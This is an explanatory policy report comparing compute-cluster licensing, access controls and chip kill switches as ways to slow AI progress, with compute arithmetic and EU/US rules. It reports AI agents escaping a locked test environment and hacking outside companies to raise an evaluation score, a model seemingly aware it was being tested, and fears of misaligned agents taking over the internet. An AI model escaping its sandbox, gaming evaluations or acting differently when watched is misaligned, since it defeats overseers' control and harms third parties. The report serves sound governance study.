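# Compute-cluster licensing, individual access controls and hardware kill switches compared as ways to slow AI capability growth

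## What are the three levers, and what would they slow?

Governments that want to slow the growth of AI capabilities can use three levers. They can license the large computing clusters that train the most advanced models, control who may use AI chips, models or research methods, or require hardware that stops working when a permission lapses. Policy researchers discussed all three before 2026. That year, staff and chief executives at the leading AI companies began to say in public that the world might need to slow down, and the choice between the levers became a practical matter.

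### How a frontier model is made

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. To make one, a developer networks thousands of specialised chips into a cluster that can work on a single job. These chips do the arithmetic of AI far more efficiently than ordinary processors. A cluster usually fills a large data centre and uses a great deal of electricity. The processing power it supplies is called compute.

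Researchers choose the model's design and training data, then start the training run. The cluster processes the data, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's many internal numbers, called weights. Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training uses more compute than any other part of development, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). After this run, further rounds of training improve particular skills.

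An AI company often uses a finished model internally before releasing it. Staff use it to write code and run experiments, including experiments for its successor. After release, the company runs many copies at once to answer customers' requests. Running a trained model is called inference.

The same chips can do all of this work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, treats a company's compute as a budget that managers divide among paying customers, safety research and new capabilities. If a rule barred new training runs, a cluster's owner could still use it to sell inference on existing models.

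Sastry and colleagues name data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, and add the people who combine them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimated that compute in frontier training runs had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Better algorithms can also bring large gains with no extra hardware. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from researchers who had about as much data and compute as their predecessors. Such advances raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, which makes any fixed limit on compute less effective.

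Research labour is changing too, because AI now does some of it. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If AI systems take over most of the work of designing and training their successors, each generation might build the next faster than people could, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Automated researchers run on chips, as Parrack points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), so more compute means more researchers and more experiments in parallel. A cap on chips is therefore beginning to limit the size of the research staff, as well as the size of training runs and experiments.

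### The three levers

Cluster licensing requires official permission to operate a cluster above a certain size, or to carry out a very large training run on it. The cutoff is called a compute threshold. The authority can attach conditions to a licence or withdraw it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sketched a version in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute supplier would check for that notice before giving access. Licensing would mainly slow training, and only at the few organisations large enough to cross the threshold.

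"Individual access controls" has no settled meaning, so here it covers rules on which people or organisations may own or rent AI chips, use a given model, or do certain kinds of research.

- **Chips.** Governments already restrict exports of AI chips to rival countries. A know-your-customer check would extend the idea to rented compute: the provider must verify who a customer is, and for what purpose, before giving access.
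- **Models.** In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported. OpenAI split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.
- **Research.** The AI Futures Project has proposed that companies use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, for AI research. That would keep the newest systems from speeding up work on their own successors.

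Restrictions on research most directly affect recursive self-improvement, while those on customers may barely affect it, because a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it in its own laboratory.

"Kill switch" also has two meanings. It can mean a chip off-switch, which is circuitry that stops or slows an AI chip unless someone renews its authorisation, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can also mean an emergency shutdown, which is an order or mechanism that stops a running AI system after somebody notices danger, at any level from software to the power supply. OpenAI did something of this kind in July 2026, when it deactivated and encrypted a research prototype that had helped to break into another company's systems. Off-switches on enough chips could slow a whole industry, whereas shutting down one system does not slow anyone else's research.

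### Why policy aims at compute

Licensing, chip off-switches and controls on chip access all work through compute, mostly for practical reasons. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI development.

Compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of chips and a noticeable amount of electricity. It is excludable because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone who obtains a copy of an algorithm or a trained model can use it and copy it again. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and operations. Analysts can also express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Its supply is also concentrated. A handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the machines that print the circuits, and according to the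 UN Scientific Advisory Board, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Compute is still an incomplete measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues warn that a specialised model could do serious harm with little compute, that progress in algorithms and hardware weakens controls over time, and that restrictions give people a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain. They also warn that controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They advise leaving small-scale computing alone and using compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. They disagreed among themselves about which mechanisms would be desirable at all.

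The levers should therefore be compared on how much each would slow capability growth, whether a government could enforce it against people who try to get round it, and what people would lose in money, benefits or privacy. The AI Futures Project argues that checks after the event are no use where a single failure would be irreversible, so it also matters a great deal whether a lever works before harm or only afterwards.

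### How slowing became a mainstream proposal

An open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023. In 2026 the pressure came from inside the industry, and Axios traces it to a series of disclosures. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June the company called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

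A week later, on 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Zvi's reprint in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* listed 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories wrote that competition keeps any company or country from slowing alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

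OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But by a rough count that Zvi quotes, only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The letter is therefore better evidence of what prominent researchers think than of opinion across the companies. The signatories also wanted different things. One OpenAI researcher wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown, while another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter didn't go nearly far enough, accused its drafters of "softpedaling". Zvi thought the letter was deliberately vague, and rightly so, because this let people sign who disagreed about the size of the risk.

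On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

Then on Saturday 12 September (dated partly from Gibson (2026), *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*), Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for an actual reduction in speed. It gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents (agents that depart from what their developers intended) might do with greater capabilities. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars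 in damage. The essay offers no model to support the timing of this forecast.

In his essay, Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each frontier company, establishing common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. In November, Amodei followed the essay with an outline for legislation.

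Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf himself did not, although he agreed that the commercial race was dangerous. He thought the proposals suited Anthropic and doubted that evaluators would stay independent at a company that could revoke their access or hire them away. Amodei had cited the supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf replied that they are there only because the government requires it. This objection has some force, and it is one reason to compare legal levers instead of relying on company promises.

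### Pacing, pausing and banning

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier models' capabilities, without necessarily stopping it. Amodei says training would continue, with enough time to make each model safe and for outsiders to check the work. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from models that weak. With current models, he thinks an extra year or two would be valuable.

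A pause stops capability growth for a time. The AI Futures Project describes a simple way to do this, which is to require companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Frontier training would stop, but companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and their human researchers could keep making inference more efficient. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Much of this dispute is about how long it will take to learn to control very capable systems, which Lifland expects to take many years.

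A ban prohibits a class of system with no set end date. The best-known example is a 2025 statement, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Much the same legal machinery could serve all three policies. For example, a licensing authority could pace development by issuing licences slowly, or pause it by no longer issuing them.

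### The case against slowing

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wants AI developed "as fast as we can" (headline, CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). He added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He called fears of extinction a "distraction" and "not grounded on science" (Ruberry, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*, 2026). His position had hardened over a few weeks, as he had earlier told laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026).

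*黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), a Chinese report on a September conference, gives Huang's argument more fully. He listed alarming forecasts that had failed, such as that AI would replace radiologists within five years. He also described recursive self-improvement as ordinary engineering, and said a company can let AI improve AI internally so long as it evaluates and tests the product before release.

The failed forecasts are a good reason to be wary of confident dates. But Huang's list included the prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, and by June Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's. The bigger problem is with his point about testing. A check at release would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test and involved a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, among other models. Nvidia also sells the chips that most of these levers would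 restrict.

Other objections concern the harm a slowdown could do. US President Donald Trump, who telephoned the same conference, called the fears a hoax and described data centres as the oil of the next 20 to 25 years. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt many people outside the industry. Delay might also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei, who argues for pacing, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

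The most common objection is that Chinese companies would catch up if American ones held back. Leavy (2026) makes it in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. China has called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The AI Futures Project answers that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, because they would have weaker models to steal or distil (use as a source of training data for their own). Parrack argues that the United States can risk pacing because its main advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. That argument depends on keeping the compute advantage, and Parrack considers the possibility that export controls might fail.

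## How much would limiting compute slow AI progress?

Cluster licences and chip off-switches both rest on the premise that a developer with less compute will make slower progress. This is only partly true, because algorithms can become more efficient even on a fixed stock of chips. The effect of a limit therefore depends on how much of recent progress came from compute and how much from algorithms, and on whether algorithms would keep improving if researchers had fewer chips to test them on.

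### How fast algorithms improve

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Models of different ages are hard to compare because benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, usually become too easy within a few years. The paper therefore fits a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year.

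They then separated algorithms from compute by assuming a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute adds to capability, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share the same algorithms and data, so differences between them should come from compute. The average value of k was 0.168. Fixing k at this value gives b for each frontier model, and b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a roughly sixfold efficiency gain each year.

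At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.7×10²⁵ in a year and 2.8×10²⁴ in two years.

The estimate is very uncertain. Its full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain, mainly because the three Llama families give different values of k. The two older families imply gains of four- or fivefold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure. Their data also stop in late 2025, before AI was doing much of the research.

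### The arithmetic of a freeze

If a government barred developers from adding to the compute they already have, the effect would depend on how fast that compute would otherwise have grown. In a 2025 essay written with Google DeepMind staff, the research group Epoch AI estimated that compute for pre-training, the initial run on large amounts of text, was growing fourfold to fivefold a year. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's figure of a doubling every six months is equivalent to fourfold growth a year.

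Efficiency also rises sixfold a year, so the effective compute in a frontier training run, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows 24- to 30-fold a year. Under a freeze on training compute, it would still grow sixfold. Because capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, it would rise at 53% to 56% of its previous rate. Ho and colleagues similarly estimate that, with training compute held fixed, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year instead of the usual 0.55.

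So a freeze would roughly halve the speed of progress. The table shows how the slowdown changes with the efficiency gain, assuming compute would otherwise have grown 4.5-fold a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Effective growth without a freeze | Effective growth with a freeze | Speed compared with before | Delay after a one-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Llama 2) | 18-fold | 4-fold | 48% | about 6 months |
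| 6-fold (average) | 27-fold | 6-fold | 54% | about 5½ months |
| 20-fold (Llama 3.1) | 90-fold | 20-fold | 67% | about 4 months |

The table understates the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year for progress at fixed compute, so during a freeze progress might continue at anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths of its old speed. The delay might also be temporary. If factories kept making chips during the freeze, developers could install them all when it ended and make up much of the lost progress.

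Cutting compute would slow progress more than freezing it, though better algorithms would gradually offset either one. If a developer lost 90% of its compute, sixfold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency would make up the loss in about 15 months.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published internal data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records.

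Kaplan attributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But Kaplan said compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, generating synthetic training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked.

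Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that money paid for serving customers, not just research, but a company whose total compute is growing this fast can release leading models from fairly modest training runs.

The disclosure alarmed some people who had hoped to slow AI through compute. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Another commenter inferred that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov, also in the thread, was less worried because Anthropic had said "most" models, which leaves room for the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have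 used more compute. Nesov guessed that an Opus 4 model had needed about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute. If that is roughly right, even a run below the threshold takes a cluster that would be hard to hide.

The slowdown would also depend on who has the better algorithms. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, a developer without its methods would need more compute to build the same model, at least until the methods leaked or somebody rediscovered them.

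### Would algorithms keep improving during a freeze?

The arithmetic above assumes that efficiency would keep rising sixfold a year whatever happened to compute. But researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so algorithmic progress might also slow if a freeze covered all of a company's compute, not only its largest training runs.

How much limiting compute would slow AI progress depends on whether research labour can substitute for compute. If it can, a company short of chips could use more researchers, human or AI, to choose better experiments and get more from each one. Otherwise, extra researchers would just produce ideas that the company lacked the compute to test.

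Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that lies between these extremes. In this formula, software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by R&D compute raised to the power 0.45. If AI gave a company ten times as much research labour with the same compute, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If R&D compute halved with the same labour, progress would slow by about 27%, and the company could make this up with 76% more labour.

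However, if AI did nearly all of the research, cutting the number of chips would reduce both terms of the formula, because automated researchers need chips too. Halving the chips would then halve the rate of progress. A limit on total compute should therefore slow progress more as AI takes over more of the research.

Recent evidence comes mainly from one company, Anthropic, whose research the evaluation group METR examined with unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

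Taken at face value, this means compute limits would slow AI progress less than they once would have. If total progress has doubled while the contribution of larger training runs has stayed the same, freezing the size of those runs would now remove less than a quarter of progress, down from almost half.

Tadepalli objects that METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute also sped up the work. Accounting for the added compute lowers AI's share from METR's 80% to less than half. Tadepalli concludes that regulation should restrict R&D compute.

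METR's failure to find a bottleneck is also weak evidence about the effects of a freeze, because Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at the time. Nobody has observed a frontier company doing research with a fixed supply of chips. Outsiders can't easily check the finding either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

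Sixfold gains might also not continue because many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If improvements work this way, some past efficiency gains came from growth in compute, and a freeze would end that source of gains. Davidson still expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute does not grow enough in that time to distort the result much. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for the effect, so they assumed that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish data that would help settle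 the question.

### How capability escapes a training threshold

Developers can also add capability in ways that a licensing threshold based on training compute does not capture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning, reuse of existing models, model expansion and extra computing at inference time. It also discusses training spread over distant sites.

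**Fine-tuning** means giving a finished model further training. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and so many people do it that regulators could hardly keep track. Larger rounds of further training can change a model dramatically. In Epoch AI's example, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Kaplan's data show a similar effect at Anthropic, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, were almost equal after pre-training, but their final scores on the company's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. A rule can count this later compute, as Anthropic did in its figure of 10²⁶. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add far more capability than a FLOP of pre-training, so total compute is a poor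 guide to capability.

**Distillation** can give a small model (the student) most of the ability of a larger one (the teacher). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the compute, and Meta used its larger Behemoth model to train its smaller Llama 4 models. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a developer could train a teacher above the compute threshold, never deploy it, and sell a student that falls below the threshold. This would get around a rule that covers only products, but a licence to train would still cover the teacher unless it belonged to someone else, such as a company in another country.

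In **model expansion**, a developer trains a small model below the threshold and then enlarges it, so the bigger model starts with much of the learning done. The evidence that frontier companies do this is thin. Nesov infers from published training curves that OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep training existing models instead of always starting from scratch. Continued training is a different technique, but it also makes it hard to decide when one training run ends and another begins. Regulators could count all the compute used to train a model and the models it was built from, but they would need good records from every developer involved.

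Reasoning at inference time improves a finished model's answers by letting it work for longer. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to reasoning training together with longer thinking, and estimates that this training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Tools such as web search and coding environments also raise performance without additional training. A threshold on training compute would not restrict any of these gains, but a limit on the total number of chips would restrict some of them, because longer reasoning uses more compute.

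**Distributed training** avoids the need for a large cluster. New methods let distant machines train one model together while exchanging data only occasionally. The machines that trained a model called INTELLECT-1 did this once every 38 minutes. Start-ups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Someone could also split a run among several cloud providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold. According to a RAND analysis cited by Ansari, the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory be hidden as 58 separate jobs.

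BLOOM, however, took 5.8×10²³ FLOP to train, about 170 times less than 10²⁶. It is still unclear whether distributed methods can keep up with the frontier, and for now they mostly threaten rules with low thresholds. Ansari warns that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade if the methods continue to scale.

There are also many AI chips outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls far enough, many other chip owners will be able to train one.

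### Lowering the threshold or measuring capability

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. New York and California both use 10²⁶ FLOP in their AI safety laws, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the Hugging Face attack had fallen outside the rules because they relied on the higher threshold alone. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

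If algorithmic progress yields sixfold gains each year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of that progress, after which the threshold would have to fall again. Legislatures are unlikely to revise it that often. A law could instead lower the threshold automatically each year or let a regulator revise it.

Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, instead recommend raising the threshold in the European Union's AI Act from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Proposals to raise and lower the threshold follow from different goals. As compute grows, more models cross any fixed threshold. A developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 18 months if its compute grew 4.5-fold a year. A regulator that wants to supervise only the few largest developers must therefore keep raising the threshold, while one that wants to catch every model above a certain level of capability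 must keep lowering it. Very low thresholds would also burden universities and ordinary businesses, and would be easier to avoid by splitting up a training run.

A regulator could also limit capability itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

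Loss does not reflect what happens after pre-training, though. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make their loss look worse at little cost, since customers do not pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think such a limit would be useful alongside other measures, but worse than other ways of pacing (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

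Kaplan also worries that limits on pre-training would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pre-training behaved better in automated tests for misalignment. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan concedes, because the best-behaved model also seemed the most aware that it was being tested.

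Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and its contribution to AI research. Nobody can run these tests until the model is trained, but developers decide roughly how much compute to use in advance, and auditors can check the amount afterwards. Epoch AI therefore suggests using compute to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, without expecting it to predict exactly what they can do.

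Those tests would have to begin before release. Anthropic's data include a model from November 2026 that the company uses internally but has not released. It scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, well above the 179.4 of Fable 5.2, its strongest public model.

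## How would licensing of compute clusters work?

Licensing makes an activity illegal until an authority permits it. Neither the European Union nor the United States has required licences for large AI clusters. Both have required developers to report large training runs, but developers did not have to wait for approval. The design of a licensing system therefore has to come from policy proposals and the parts of those reporting rules that lawmakers could reuse.

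### What the licence would cover

A government could license the data centre, the stock of chips that a company holds, or each large training run.

Data centres are the easiest to inspect because they stay in one place. But the owner is often a cloud company that rents out its machines and may know little about what its customers train on them. A developer could also rent space in several data centres that are each too small to need a licence.

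Licensing a company's whole stock of chips would close that gap, because the authority would add up the chips at all of the company's sites. The authority would need a register of who owns which chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors. However, a licence based on chips held would also apply to many companies that never build a frontier model, since the leading developers use only part of the world's AI compute.

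Licensing each training run comes closest to controlling what worries governments, the creation of new and more capable models. It would not cover the smaller experiments researchers use to find better algorithms. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang", in which a company accumulates unused improvements while it waits for permission to train, then can apply them all at once when the authority approves the next run. Rivals might also steal them in the meantime. To slow progress and not just postpone it, a government would need some control over experiments too.

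The most practical arrangement is probably to license whoever operates a large cluster and to require separate approval for very large runs on it.

### From application to withdrawal

A company that wanted to operate a cluster of, say, 150,000 H100s would submit a licence application giving the cluster's location, owner, number and type of chips, network and main users. Before a very large training run, the company would also state how much compute it planned to use, what it expected the model to be able to do and how it would keep the model under control. Barnett and colleagues describe an existing plan, *A Narrow Path*, that combines licences based on compute thresholds with safety justifications of this kind. That plan aims to prevent superintelligence for two decades, so its licences would be stricter than pacing requires. Sastry and colleagues also consider requiring several parties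 to consent before a risky run can start.

The authority could then attach conditions to its approval. It might require the company to protect the model's weights from theft, admit independent testers, keep the cluster below a certain size or use it only for certain purposes.

Once the cluster was running, the company would file regular reports. Cloud providers already record much of the necessary information for billing and fraud detection, including the types of chip a customer uses, the number of hours, the network layout and the power draw. Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as possible today. However, each provider's records cover only its own business, and they do not cover data centres that a developer runs for itself, so a licence would have to require equivalent records there.

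Inspectors would count the chips and compare the company's reports with its logs and electricity use. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres as highly ready. They give a medium rating to auditors stationed inside AI companies and to criteria for choosing which data centres to watch, both of which would take significant work. They rate special monitoring hardware and software low. The paper calls these ratings preliminary, but if they are right, an authority could start with human inspectors without waiting for new chips. It would still have to hire people who understand frontier training, and inspecting declared clusters would not reveal undeclared ones.

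A licence that expired after, say, a year would put the burden on the company to show that it still met the conditions. Renewal would also give the authority a regular chance to change the threshold as algorithms improved.

Withdrawing a licence is more awkward, because the chips remain in the building and customers may depend on them. The authority could order the company to stop training but let it keep serving existing models. It could enforce this by limiting the connections between chips, which Barnett and colleagues list among the controls ready for use in data centres. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group can answer a customer's question. This partial sanction is also a more believable threat than closing the whole site.

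### What EU and US law has required

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer has to assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The developer does not need permission to start or finish the training run.

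These duties are in force. The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems in 2026, but the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide information, wherever the company is based.

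Losing the European market would be a serious penalty, so the Act may influence how companies train models. But it mainly governs models offered in Europe. A company in California could train a model for its own research and never offer it in Europe.

Technical standards for general-purpose models are also missing. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, but following it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following standards would.

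In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set two reporting thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP for training a model, and, for clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The networking test distinguished machines that can train one model together from a warehouse of loosely connected computers. The thresholds triggered only reporting, and the government revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone learned how well it worked against companies that wanted to avoid it. Ansari still counts it as evidence that such reporting is administratively possible.

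Both systems relied on developers' own figures for training compute. Ansari found no independent technical way to check those figures in the EU, the United States or the UK, where testing is voluntary. The EU's Act partly addresses the problem of outdated thresholds by letting the Commission update the number, but there is no formula for when or by how much. Even without a formal threshold, courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of how risky a model is, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

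### What different thresholds would catch

The American cluster threshold can be turned into a number of chips. An H100 is rated at about 9.9×10¹⁴ operations per second for dense 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, so:

10²⁰ ÷ (9.9×10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If the cluster reaches 40% of its rated speed, it performs 4×10¹⁹ operations per second, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same calculation for smaller clusters gives these times:

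| Cluster | Share of the US cluster threshold | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1% | about 10 months | about 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10% | 29 days | about 10 months |
| 25,000 H100s | 25% | 12 days | about 4 months |
| 101,000 H100s | 100% | 3 days | 29 days |

A company with 25,000 H100s could therefore have trained a model above the order's model threshold in four months while staying far below its cluster threshold. To cover every 10²⁶ FLOP run that takes up to a year, licensing would have to start at clusters of about 8,000 H100s. For 10²⁵ FLOP runs, the threshold would be about 800, which would bring in many organisations that do not intend to train a frontier model.

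A law would also have to specify the number format used to count operations. An H100 is rated for about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit formats, so a threshold that counted those would apply to a cluster of about 50,500 chips. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether rented chips and linked sites count.

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP per training run would cover some of the biggest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its estimate of about 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP is the highest in Epoch AI's database, as Our World in Data reported in December 2026. The threshold would miss most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year. Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many leading models it would miss, because about half of the 1,102 notable models in the database have no compute figure, and many of the gaps are among the newest leading models.

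A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would catch more of them, but would also reach developers well behind the frontier.

### Conditions on what a cluster does

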